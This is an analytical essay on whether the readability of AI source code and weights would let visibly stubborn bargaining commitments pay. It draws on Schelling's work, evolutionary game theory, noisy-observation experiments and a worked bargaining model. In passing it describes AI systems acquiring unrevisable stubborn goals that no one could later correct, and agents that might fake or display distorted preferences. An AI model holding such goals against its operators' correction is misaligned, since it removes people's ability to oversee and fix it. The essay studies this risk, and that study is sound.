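# How transparency of AI source code and weights changes the value of inflexible commitment

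## The question and what it takes for a commitment to pay

Suppose two companies can earn a surplus by working together, but only if they first agree how to divide it. The first company's owners have forbidden its negotiator to accept less than 70 per cent, and nobody can reach them before the deadline to change that mandate. The second company has read the mandate, so it knows it can have 30 per cent or nothing, and it will probably sign if 30 per cent is worth having. If the first company had been free to haggle, it might have ended up with closer to half.

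Economists have discussed this effect since the 1950s. The practical problem among people has always been that nobody can see another person's resolve very well. Software may be different, because an outsider can in principle read a program's source code or examine a neural network's weights. The question is whether this transparency would make stubbornness benefit AI systems more than it ever benefited people, and whether competition would then spread systems whose goals no one can change.

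### Why losing the freedom to concede can help

The classic account is *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) by the economist Thomas Schelling, which deals with the part of bargaining where more for one side means less for the other. There is usually a range of prices that both sides prefer to no deal. Each side would accept its worst price in that range if nothing else could save the deal, and each knows this about the other, so the situation alone doesn't determine the price. Schelling looked to tactics to explain it, above all the tactic of voluntarily and irreversibly giving up one's own choices. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

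His best-known illustration is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the seller knows how much the buyer values the house, the buyer achieves little by announcing a limit of $16,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above the limit now costs him more than $21,000, so he would rather walk away. He shows the seller the bet, and the seller accepts $16,000 if that is still better than keeping the house. The bet helps the buyer by removing the option of paying more, which he would have been tempted to use.

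*Commitment* has a fairly settled meaning in this literature. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines it as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that going back on it would be impossible or would leave the actor worse off. It calls a commitment credible when others believe the actor will follow through.

### Four conditions

A binding commitment raises a bargainer's share only if the other side sees it, understands it, believes that nobody can undo it, and can still adjust to it. Schelling's essay describes a way for each of these conditions to fail.

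A buyer who commits in secret gives up flexibility and gains nothing. The other side may also deliberately avoid learning of a commitment. Schelling remarked that a kidnapper can expect no ransom if he cannot get a message to the family. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, two AI agents decide what to commit to before they bargain, and one might deliberately close the channel through which it learns of the other's commitments, to show that those commitments cannot influence it. DiGiovanni adds that this is risky, since the other agent might do the same.

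For a commitment to work, the opponent must understand it as well as see it. Schelling thought that firm commitments usually rest on a principle, such as profit sharing, because it is hard to believe that anyone would refuse to move from some odd figure just over $2. If the terms are vague, the opponent can also talk the committed party out of its position by arguing that a concession would not break them.

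The bet on the house is weaker than it looks because the third party can cancel it. He collects only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which the buyer will not do, so the bet is worth almost nothing to him. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that buying them all out would cost too much, or with an institution whose business depends on its reputation for never renegotiating. For an AI system, the obvious counterpart to the third party is the developer or operator who can retrain it.

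Last, the other party must still be able to concede. Suppose a buyer and seller bargain by letter, and each letter binds its writer once signed. If the buyer signs a letter offering $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is in the post, there is no sale. In Schelling's account, which borrows a phrase from accident law, a commitment works by leaving the other party the "last clear chance" to avoid the loss. It fails when that party has already given up that chance, when the demand exceeds what it can concede, or when a seller is angry enough to keep the house out of spite.

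### Rigid demands, conditional rules and fixed goals

An *inflexible commitment* is a disposition to hold to a demand or goal whatever the other side does. A *conditional commitment* is equally binding, but it commits to a rule whose action depends on what the other side is committed to. In a simplified example from DiGiovanni, Alice is bound to a program that demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in to such a demand. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Such rules are stable when they form a *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs, each able to read the other before acting, where neither owner would gain by switching to a different program while the other program stays the same.

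Committing to one demand also differs from having a fixed goal from which many demands follow. Schelling came close to this distinction when he described two ways of using an agent to bargain. One is to send a messenger with instructions he cannot change. The other is to use someone with incentives of his own, as a motorist does when his insurance company handles a claim. The insurer has to carry out its threats to sue because it will face other claimants later. The messenger's instructions cover a single bargain, while the insurer's incentives lead it to take a hard line in case after case, including cases nobody foresaw.

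A goal works like the insurer's incentives. An agent that regards any share below 70 per cent as worse than no deal has the advantage of needing no separate instruction for each negotiation, because the goal applies to all of them. But an observer who knows the goal must still work out what it implies for a particular negotiation.

An *unrevisable goal* is one that neither the agent nor its operator can later change. This is different from stubbornness, and an agent can have either without the other. An agent built with the permanent goal of maximising its income would accept the 30 per cent in the opening example, because 30 per cent is better than nothing. And a company can hold a system to a single price for one afternoon even if it could retrain that system the next day. Anyone who argues that bargaining pressure will produce permanent stubborn goals has to explain both the permanence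 and the stubbornness.

### Preferences, fitness and observability

Economists have tools for studying whether such goals would spread through a population. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, credit Schelling with an early version of the idea that a player may do better by pursuing something other than its own payoff. That paper and *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, both use the *indirect evolutionary approach*. In this approach, agents act on the goals that make up their *preference type*, and their choices earn them *fitness*, the payoff that determines which types become common.

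A *stubborn type* always demands a fixed large share, while a *flexible type* takes the best deal available against the opponent it sees. When the stubborn type turns down 40 per cent, it acts as its preferences require but gains no fitness from the encounter. Heifetz and colleagues separate two effects of such preferences. The direct effect comes through the agent's own actions and tends to be a loss, since the agent is no longer maximising its payoff. The indirect effect comes through how others respond, and it can outweigh the loss. Types with higher payoffs then become more common. In their account, this can happen because successful agents have more descendants, because others imitate their decision rules, or because they take part in a larger share of the dealings.

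The indirect effect depends on other agents knowing whom they face. *Observability*, written *p*, is the probability that an agent learns its opponent's true preference type before acting. Schelling also explored this idea informally, by imagining a society in which only the members of one cult treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everyone knows who belongs, only members can commit themselves, so they win their bargains. If nobody can tell, the words are much less useful. Formal models generally find that the advantage of a distorted preference disappears when preferences are private.

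People fall somewhere between the two extremes. They have reputations, and their faces sometimes reveal what they intend, but they can also pretend. Schelling noted that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is obstinate. This suggests that *p* among humans is above zero, though no one knows how far above.

### What an outsider can inspect in an AI system

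A reader can learn much about how an ordinary program will behave from its *source code*, the instructions that programmers wrote. If a trading program contains a line that rejects every offer below 70 per cent, a competent reader can find it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that modern AI systems learn to do tasks from large amounts of data instead of following hand-written instructions. A neural network passes information through layers of connected units, and during training an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called *weights*, whenever the model makes mistakes. The code specifies the number of layers, how the units connect and how training adjusts the weights. Two systems can run the same code with different weights, and one may concede easily while the other never does, so reading the code alone reveals little about either system's goals.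 *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) accordingly treats exchanging source code as a way for software agents in a narrow sense to negotiate, and proposes other kinds of commitment for agents based on language models.

Access to the weights brings an outsider much closer to knowing how a model will behave. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe the weights as the component that defines a model's behaviour. They also warn that developers often call a release "open" when they have published only the weights and withheld the training data or parts of the code. Someone who has the weights can run the model in any situation and see what it does. They can also alter it, which matters for any claim that a goal is permanent.

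He cannot easily read the weights. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) recounts that in the early days of the field, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts set every connection of their small networks by hand, and anyone could follow what each one was for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, written while he was running the AI company Anthropic, Dario Amodei describes the inside of a current system as "vast matrices of billions of numbers". Those numbers contain all of the learned behaviour, in a form that no one designed for reading.

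*Interpretability* refers to methods for working out from a model's internals what it represents, computes or aims at. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for one branch of this work, according to *Mechanistic?* (2024). The first explicit definition followed in 2021 and compared the task to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers in this tradition usually assume that a network's internal activity encodes "features", roughly the concepts it works with, and that successive layers combine them in "circuits". Amodei gives the example of a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers could watch the feature for Dallas activate one for Texas, and then see Texas and "capital" together lead to Austin. He says Anthropic had found over 30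 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, while even a small model may contain perhaps a billion or more concepts.

That was in 2025, and AI systems have since begun to do some of the reading. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read small networks from their raw weights alone, though its edits to larger language models relied on code and repeated evaluation. The networks that the paper itself examines have between 105 and 38,401 weights, far short of billions. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) strongly supports the direction, though not the hype, and notes that existing methods already find far more material than anyone can read. A goal is also harder to find than the feature for Texas.

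An inspector also needs to know that the model she examined is the one she is dealing with. *Attestation* is meant to show this through hardware or cryptographic proof that a particular program or set of weights produced an output.

### The argument as a chain

With these terms in place, the argument that transparency favours stubborn machines has four steps.

1. Outsiders can inspect an AI system far more thoroughly than they can inspect a person.
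2. Inspection makes the system's preferences observable, so that *p* rises well above its human level.
3. When others can see that an agent is stubborn, they give way to it, and it earns more than a flexible agent would.
4. Competition among AI systems, and among the firms and states that use them, spreads whatever earns more, and so it selects for visibly stubborn goals.

Each step can fail while the others hold. The second is already in some doubt because of the limits on what a reader can learn from a set of weights. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä points out that early writers on AI safety imagined elegant machines checking each other's source code, whereas systems that grow out of current methods may be about as opaque to one another as human brains are. She adds that if being readable gets them better deals, agents may have reason to redesign themselves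 so that others can read them. The third step assumes all four of Schelling's conditions, but high observability delivers at most the first two. A rival may see and understand a goal perfectly and still expect the operator to change it next week, or may have a fixed goal of its own. The fourth condition concerns the machine's owner as well as its victim, because the owner has to want a stubborn machine.

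The stakes are long-term because a goal can spread by giving its holders an advantage in bargaining, even if nobody would choose it on reflection. If the goal also can't be revised, and the systems that hold it come to control a large share of the world's resources, no one could correct it later.

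## What evolutionary models say about goals that others can see

The buyer in Schelling's house example binds himself on purpose. But a stubborn goal could also spread without anyone choosing it, if agents that have it earn more than agents that don't. Economists have modelled this process for people and firms since the early 1990s. Their results depend heavily on *p*, the chance that an agent learns what its opponent wants.

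### How preferences evolve

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, apply it to a small version of the ultimatum game. A proposer divides a resource of size 2 with a responder, offering either an equal split or a small amount ε. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Self-interested agents care only about their own share. Vengeful agents also enjoy rejecting an offer of ε, more than they would enjoy receiving ε. Every agent plays both roles, but vengefulness affects only how it acts as a responder.

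Agents meet in pairs, the fitter type becomes more common, and the new mix of types plays again. Fitness is the amount of the resource an agent gets, and the pleasure of revenge does not count toward it. Agents in this model can respond to their circumstances, whereas older evolutionary models gave each agent a fixed action. A proposer can therefore treat a vengeful responder differently from a meek one if it can tell which type it is facing.

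Güth and Yaari assumed that the proposer can see the responder's type. Suppose ε is 0.1. A proposer offers a vengeful responder 1, because a smaller offer would be rejected and leave him with nothing. He offers a self-interested responder only 0.1. Vengeful agents therefore earn ten times as much as self-interested ones in the responder role. Both types earn the same as proposers, so the vengeful type takes over. Rejecting a low offer would reduce a vengeful agent's payoff, but it never has to do so, because proposers who can see its type don't make it low offers.

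Huck and Oechssler doubted that people can usually recognise a vengeful responder, since every responder has a reason to imitate one. In their model, proposers know only how many agents of each type there are. The vengeful type dies out in a large population that starts out mostly self-interested, but it can win in a small one. A vengeful agent that rejects a mean offer loses ε, while the proposer loses almost the whole resource. Because no agent plays against itself, a vengeful agent has one fewer rejecter among its opponents than a self-interested agent does. When every proposer makes the mean offer, this gives the vengeful type higher fitness if the population is smaller than 2/ε, or 20 agents when ε is 0.1. In a group of ten, rejecting offers lowers a vengeful agent's average payoff by 0.05 per game, but facing one fewer rejecter raises it by about 0.11.

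They show that a large population divided into small enough groups also ends up making fair offers nearly all the time. So stubbornness can spread without observability when there are few competitors and a rival's loss is nearly as useful as one's own gain. That may matter in an industry with a handful of large developers.

### Why a small distortion costs almost nothing

The vengeful type has a preference designed for one game. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) gives a more general argument. Let *x* be an agent's own action, *y* its opponent's action, and Π(*x*, *y*) its fitness. The agent acts as though its payoff were Π plus a distortion *B*. The number *t* measures the strength of the distortion, which is zero when *t* is zero. Each agent can see the other's type, and they play the equilibrium that follows from their types.

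Start with two undistorted agents and raise *t* slightly for one of them. Its fitness changes by

(∂Π/∂*x*) × (change in *x*) + (∂Π/∂*y*) × (change in *y*).

An undistorted agent has already chosen the *x* that maximises Π, so ∂Π/∂*x* is zero and a small step away lowers Π directly by only an amount proportional to *t* squared. The step also affects Π through the opponent, which sees that it is dealing with a different sort of agent, expects a different *x*, and changes *y* in response. The first-order effect of this change need not be zero, and for a small enough *t* it outweighs the direct loss.

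Whether it helps or hurts depends on the game. Under conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium, the population evolves towards a positive or negative *t* according to the sign of

(∂Π/∂*y*) × (∂²Π/∂*x*∂*y*) × (∂²*B*/∂*x*∂*t*).

The factor ∂Π/∂*y* is positive if an agent gains when its opponent does more. The cross effect ∂²Π/∂*x*∂*y* is positive if more action by one side makes the other want to do more. The last factor is positive if a higher *t* makes the agent do more. When all three are positive, for example, a positive distortion spreads.

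Their main application is optimism. Each agent chooses how much to put into an activity, and its fitness is (α − *by* − *x*)*x*, where *x* is its own choice and *y* is the other agent's. An optimist of type *t* overestimates α by *t*. When *b* is positive, the agents resemble two firms whose output drives down each other's price.

Suppose α = 19 and *b* = ½. Two realists each produce 7.6 and earn 57.76. If an optimist with *t* = 1 replaced one of them and the rival did not notice, the rival would still produce 7.6, and the optimist would produce 8.1 and earn 57.51, a loss of 0.25. But the rival does notice and cuts back to 7.47. The optimist then produces 8.13 and earns 58.02, while the rival's earnings fall to 55.75. With *t* = 0.1, the optimist loses only 0.0025 if the rival does not notice and gains 0.048 if it does. Too large a distortion leaves the optimist worse off than a realist.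 With *t* = 4, for example, the optimist would earn only 55.80.

Heifetz and colleagues prove that the population converges on a single type, *b*²α/(4 + 2*b* − *b*²), which is 1 in this example. The result holds from any starting mix that contains every type, and for any process in which fitter types grow faster. They prove it by removing every type that does worse than some other type against all possible opponents, then repeating this with the remaining types until only one is left. Convergence is a stronger result than showing that an optimistic population could resist a few realists, because it also explains how optimism would become common.

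Once everyone is an optimist, everyone produces 8 and earns 56, less than the realists earned before. Each optimist had gained by making its rivals limit production, and no rival does that anymore.

When *b* is negative, the agents' efforts help each other, so one agent's optimism makes the other work harder too. With α = 11 and *b* = −½, the population again settles at *t* = 1, but this time fitness rises, from 53.8 to 56. Both ∂Π/∂*y* and the cross effect change sign, so their product is still positive.

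Heifetz and colleagues also connect optimism to people's tendency to hold on to beliefs despite contrary evidence. An optimist that corrected its estimate of α from experience would lose its advantage, so selection favours agents that fail to learn. This failure to learn is the closest their model comes to a goal that can't be revised.

A different application lets agents care about each other's fitness. The weight they give to the other's fitness settles at −*b*/(2 + *b*). When *b* is ¼, the weight is −1/9, and agents become spiteful enough to give up a little of their own fitness to reduce the other's. When *b* is −¼, the weight is 1/7, and agents become mildly altruistic. The selection process and the degree of observability are the same in both cases.

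*What to maximize if you must*, by Aviad Heifetz and colleagues, shows that some degree of almost any kind of distortion helps an agent in almost every game. The theorem does not specify the direction of the distortion, so it does not make a general case for stubbornness. In a game where a little altruism raises an agent's fitness, a little spite lowers it. The theorem also concerns small distortions, and refusing ever to take less than 70 per cent is a large departure from taking the best deal available. Finally, the proof of convergence assumes a single equilibrium, while bargaining over a fixed surplus usually has many. Heifetz and Ella Segev did use the convergence results to study how toughness could evolve under certain bargaining rules, where each side has private information. The method can therefore support a case for toughness, but only one that depends on the details of the bargain.

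### When others see preferences only some of the time

All of this assumes that *p* is 1. In their section on imperfect observability, Heifetz and colleagues let agents see each other's types in a share *p* of encounters. In the rest, an agent knows only the average type in the population. The optimism that evolves is then

2*pb*²α / (8 + 4*b* − 2*b*² − (1 − *p*)*b*³).

With the same numbers as before, *t* settles at about 0.10 when *p* is 0.1, 0.50 when *p* is 0.5, and 0.90 when *p* is 0.9. The distortion is almost proportional to observability and disappears only when *p* is zero. If people's preferences were visible three times in ten and machines' preferences nine times in ten, machines would evolve about three times the distortion. Nobody has measured either figure, but of these models, this one most clearly supports the idea that transparency would strengthen an effect already present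 among people. Transparency would also strengthen altruism in the games that favour it.

Heifetz and colleagues get the same formula for a different situation, in which agents always see each other's types but spend some of their time on tasks with no opponent. If only one encounter in ten is strategic, optimism settles at the same low level as when types are visible one time in ten. A distorted goal only does harm when there is no opponent to influence. An AI system that mostly writes code or summarises documents would therefore face little pressure toward distorted goals, however transparent it was.

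Agents might also try to look more distorted than they are. In another version of the model, each agent displays a type, and its payoff falls by *c* times the squared gap between the displayed type and the true one. When *c* is 1, true optimism in the running example settles at 0.80 and displayed optimism at 1.00. When *c* is 0.1, true optimism falls to 0.29, but displayed optimism hardly changes. Opponents learn how much to discount what they see, so they are not fooled. The model holds *c* fixed, though the ability to deceive may also evolve.

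Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can get around the problem of hidden preferences. In this model, two agents that respond to each other's last action end up at the same equilibrium as two agents that know each other's types. Heifetz and colleagues conclude that assuming equilibrium play may not be wildly inaccurate even where agents can't see each other's preferences, provided that learning is faster than evolution. A long public record of an AI's behaviour could provide some of the benefit that people hope to get from reading its source code or weights.

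### Efficiency and the secret handshake

The models so far place an agent's type on a single line, from more to less optimistic or from kind to spiteful. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya instead allowed any preferences over the outcomes of a game. They found that when preferences are observable, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no strategy would give everyone higher fitness if everyone adopted it. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in terms of fitness, meaning that no agent could raise its fitness by acting differently on its own.

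A prisoner's dilemma shows why the two conditions differ. Two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

Suppose that everyone defects and a new type appears that cooperates with its own kind, which it can recognise, and defects against everyone else. (An agent that is indifferent between the outcomes could follow this rule, since it has no reason to prefer any other action.) The new type gets 1 against the old population, as everyone else does, and 3 against its own kind. It never does worse than the others and sometimes does better, so it spreads. Game theorists call this a secret handshake. When preferences are observable, any outcome that gives players less fitness than they could jointly achieve is open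 to this kind of invasion. This includes the outcome in which the optimistic firms each earned 56, because two firms that recognised each other and produced 6.33 each would each earn about 60.

The handshake fails if players can't recognise each other's types, because the new type must then cooperate with everyone or with no one. Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash equilibrium and the evolution of preferences*, showed that when types are hidden, the overall pattern of play must be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game. Otherwise, some action would do better than the ones people were taking, and a type that always took it would spread because nobody could notice it and respond. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo (2001) found that agents who maximise fitness are stable when preferences are completely hidden.

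For cases in between, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya suppose that each agent sees the other's type with probability *p*, independently of whether the other sees its own, and otherwise learns nothing. For outcomes in which agents do not randomise, the efficiency result still holds when *p* is close to 1, and stable outcomes must still be Nash equilibria when *p* is close to zero. However, while every strict Nash equilibrium (one where any deviation makes the deviator worse off) is stable when preferences are completely hidden, an inefficient one may stop being stable as soon as *p* rises above zero.

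In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose the new type cooperates when it sees its own kind and defects when it sees nothing. If each agent recognizes the other with independent probability *p*, two such agents both cooperate with probability *p*², one exploits the other with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and otherwise both defect. Each gets 1 + 2*p* on average, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection for any *p* above zero. This result depends on the payoffs. If a lone cooperator gets −3 instead of 0, the average becomes 1 − *p* + 3*p*², and the handshake is an advantage only when *p* is above one third, because being exploited by one's own kind is now a serious loss and happens often when recognition is unreliable.

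The signal in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model may be rare, but it fully reveals the opponent's preferences. Pardo's *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (2017) shows that if the signal is instead almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, no matter how often agents receive it. Suppose that one agent in a hundred is of a new, cooperative type, the rest are defectors, and a test identifies types correctly 60 per cent of the time. More than 98 per cent of the agents that the test identifies as cooperators will be defectors, so a cooperator that trusted the test would lose more to them than it gained from its own kind.

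This distinction matters for what counts as transparency in an AI system, and a single number *p* does not capture it. A decisive line of source code that outsiders can read only occasionally resembles a rare but conclusive signal. An examination of weights that only slightly shifts the odds about a system's goals remains inconclusive even if someone does it every time.

The efficiency result also bears on the stubborn type that demands 70 per cent. Suppose that two flexible agents split a surplus of 100 evenly, a flexible agent accepts 30 from a stubborn one, and two stubborn agents get nothing. Visible stubbornness spreads at first, because stubborn agents earn 70 from nearly everyone they meet while they are rare. As they multiply, they meet each other more often, and their growth stops when they make up 40 per cent of the population. Both types then average 42, although an even split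 would have given everyone 50.

But the mixture wastes part of the surplus, so it can't be stable if every kind of preference may arise. For example, an agent that demanded 70 from flexible agents, took 30 from stubborn ones and split evenly with its own kind would average 54 when it first appeared. It couldn't remain the only type, because stubborn agents would exploit it once it became common. An even split lasts only if enough agents refuse to deal with visibly stubborn opponents and accept the loss, which is small on average while such opponents are rare. The vengeful responders in the ultimatum game behave this way.

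Observability makes commitment possible for everyone. A stubborn agent can show that it won't back down, but other agents can also identify it and treat it differently. Which effect is stronger depends on the preferences available to the population. If agents can only be stubborn or accommodating, stubbornness spreads. If they can respond to each other's types in more complicated ways, an outcome must be efficient to be stable. Heifetz and colleagues point out, however, that when preferences are only partly observable, the pressure toward efficiency can conflict with the pressure toward Nash equilibrium, and there may be no stable outcome.

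### Whether slight noise destroys the advantage

The evolutionary models mostly vary how often agents see each other's preferences. A parallel debate concerns agents who always receive a signal, but one that may be wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, observed that models of commitment assume that one side moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. He kept the first assumption, relaxed the second, and concluded that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage.

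*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tests this reasoning with a game in which a leader chooses to be aggressive or moderate, and a follower then chooses to yield or stand firm. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is moderate | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

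If the follower sees the leader's choice, she yields to an aggressive leader and stands firm against a moderate one. The leader therefore chooses aggression and gets 4.80 instead of 3.20.

Suppose that the follower sees the wrong choice 1 per cent of the time, and that she is certain the leader will be aggressive. If her signal shows a moderate leader, she assumes it is an error and yields anyway. The leader would then do better to be moderate and collect 6.40, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to be aggressive. If she is instead certain that the leader will be moderate, she stands firm whatever she sees, and the leader can do no better than be moderate. This is the only equilibrium in which neither side randomises, and it removes the leader's advantage. The same argument holds for an error rate of one in a million.

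van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on ruling out randomised strategies. In Huck and Müller's game with 1 per cent noise, there is another equilibrium in which the leader is aggressive 99 per cent of the time. A signal of moderation is now equally likely to be a mistake or the truth, so the follower pays attention to it. She yields about half the time when she gets this signal, and always yields when she sees aggression. The leader earns about 4.78 on average, and still earns 4.60 when the noise rises to 10 per cent. As the noise disappears, the outcome approaches the one with perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended this to games with several leaders and followers. Outside special cases in which payoffs happen to line up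 exactly, small noise always leaves an equilibrium close to at least one of the outcomes that perfect observation would support.

To test which equilibrium people would reach, Huck and Müller recruited 120 economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin and assigned 40 to each of three versions, with no noise, 1 per cent noise and 10 per cent noise. Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who kept their roles for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy versions, a leader hid his choice inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the signal written on the outside was true. The follower chose based on the signal and then opened the envelope. The table gives the number of leaders, out of 20, who chose aggression.

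| Round | No noise | 1 per cent noise | 10 per cent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

With 10 per cent noise, the first round roughly matched Bagwell's prediction. Leaders then became more aggressive as they gained experience, and most followers who saw aggression yielded. With 1 per cent noise, nearly everyone had reached the outcome with a first-mover advantage by the last round. Oddly, leaders ended up less aggressive when there was no noise. Huck and Müller attribute this mainly to boredom, because the game without noise was so simple that some students seemed to switch just for a change, but they say a vague concern for fairness may also have contributed. A few followers also refused to yield when they saw that the leader was aggressive, even though yielding would have earned them more. The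 published version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* covers four versions of the game and likewise finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

Twenty leaders per version over five rounds is not much evidence, and a theoretical result points the other way. Oechssler and Schlag (2001) analyzed Bagwell's game under a wide range of evolutionary and learning processes. Almost all of them allowed the outcome without a first-mover advantage, and many allowed only that outcome. This result matters more here than it would in a debate about what rational players should do, because the question is what competition would select.

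The randomised equilibrium can be read as a population in which 99 per cent of leaders have aggressive preferences and 1 per cent have moderate ones. If the moderate leaders died out, followers would stop heeding signals of moderation, and a new moderate leader would benefit from their inattention. The aggressive majority depends on followers reading the signals, and the few moderate leaders keep them doing so. Oechssler and Schlag's result casts doubt on whether a real population would reach this mixture.

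The students also knew exactly how many chips in the urn, 1 or 10, would produce a false signal. Someone who reads an AI system's weights and concludes that it will never accept less than 70 per cent does not know how often such readings are wrong, so she has to guess how far to trust the signal before deciding whether to yield.

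## The case that readable AI makes visible stubbornness pay

People can pretend to be stubborn, so their opponents learn to discount apparent stubbornness, and someone who really can't back down gains less from it than he would if they could tell. On the view set out here, AI systems could avoid this problem by letting others inspect their source code and weights. A flexible system could no longer pass for a stubborn one, so the rewards of stubbornness would go to the systems that really were stubborn.

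*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the value of commitment with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, she gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither swerves, both get nothing. A driver who merely announces that she will go straight may achieve little, because the other can pretend not to hear or believe her. If she can credibly commit to going straight, the other driver's best response is to swerve.

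Dafoe and colleagues think that trusted hardware and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) will let people delegate increasingly sophisticated commitments to machines. They warn that commitment is often essential to credible threats as well as credible promises. They also suggest that the easiest commitments to make may be unconditional ones by a single party, which require only some way of changing one's own options or incentives, while conditional ones are typically much harder to construct. If inspecting an AI makes its commitments credible, then simple stubbornness may be the first kind of commitment to benefit.

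### A worked bargain

In the earlier example of agents that insist on 70 per cent, everyone could see whom they were facing. Here they sometimes can't, which shows how visible stubbornness must be to be an advantage. The surplus is now 1, and the stubborn demand is *s* = 0.7. A flexible agent recognises a stubborn one with probability *p* and then accepts the remaining 0.3. Otherwise it demands half, so the demands add up to more than 1 and both get nothing. As before, two flexible agents split the surplus evenly and two stubborn ones get nothing.

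Let *x* be the stubborn share of the population. A stubborn agent earns something only when it meets a flexible agent that recognises it, so its average payoff is

(1 − *x*)*ps*.

A flexible agent gets half from its own kind and 1 − *s* from the stubborn agents it recognises, which gives

(1 − *x*)/2 + *xp*(1 − *s*).

When stubborn agents are very rare, *x* is close to zero, so stubbornness spreads if *ps* is greater than ½. That means *p* must be greater than 1/(2*s*), or about 0.71. Below that level, stubbornness fails too often against opponents that don't notice it.

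The stubborn share stops growing when the two payoffs are equal, which happens at

*x* = (*ps* − ½)/(*p* − ½).

| Observability *p* | Stubborn share | Failed bargains | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 0.448 |
| 0.9 | 32.5% | 15% | 0.425 |
| 1.0 | 40% | 16% | 0.420 |

Better visibility lowers everyone's payoff in this example. It prevents some accidental clashes between flexible and stubborn agents, but it also increases the number of stubborn agents, and the second effect is larger all the way up to *p* = 1.

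The calculation assumes that a flexible agent demands half when it can't tell whom it is facing. It could instead ask for 0.3, which is compatible with either type's demand. Demanding half earns (1 − *x*)/2 on average, which is more than 0.3 as long as *x*, the stubborn share of the population, is below 40 per cent. At *p* = 0.8, demanding half earns 0.4. The stubborn share stays below 40 per cent whenever *p* is below 1, and at *p* = 1 no one is unsure, so demanding half is the right choice throughout. This result applies to stubbornness entering a flexible population. If most agents were already stubborn, an unsure agent would do better to ask for 0.3.

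Optimism in Heifetz and colleagues' model grew almost in proportion to *p*, but stubbornness here spreads only once *p* passes a threshold. Raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 has no effect, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 makes a fifth of the population stubborn. If people are below the threshold and machines above it, AI could have a kind of stubbornness that never took hold among humans. The threshold also falls as the demand rises. An agent that always demands 0.6 needs others to recognise it 83 per cent of the time, but one that always demands 0.9 needs only 56 per cent, as long as its opponents would rather have 0.1 than nothing.

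The example also assumes that nobody mistakes a flexible agent for a stubborn one. False alarms would cause the same problem as the unreliable test for cooperators did earlier, because most flagged agents would be flexible while stubborn ones were rare. Giving way makes sense only when a flagged agent has at least a 40 per cent chance of being stubborn. If an inspection catches 80 per cent of stubborn agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of flexible ones, stubborn agents gain nothing until they make up about 0.8 per cent of the population. If it wrongly flags 10 per cent, they need to make up almost 8 per cent. A lone stubborn person in a large population would therefore gain nothing, but a developer could reach the required share immediately by releasing many copies of a stubborn system at once.

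### Greedy demands and fair ones

The example allows only one fixed demand, and this restriction affects the result. Once 40 per cent of agents insist on 0.7, a newcomer that insists on 0.8 earns 0.48 from the flexible majority, while everyone else earns 0.42. A newcomer with a higher demand earns even more. But an agent can also insist just as stubbornly on an even split.

Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, studies a population of "obstinate" and "sophisticated" agents. These correspond to stubborn and flexible agents, except that an obstinate agent's fixed demand need not be large. Agents may recognise each other's strategies. When everyone knows how much there is to divide, evolution favours obstinate agents that insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split.

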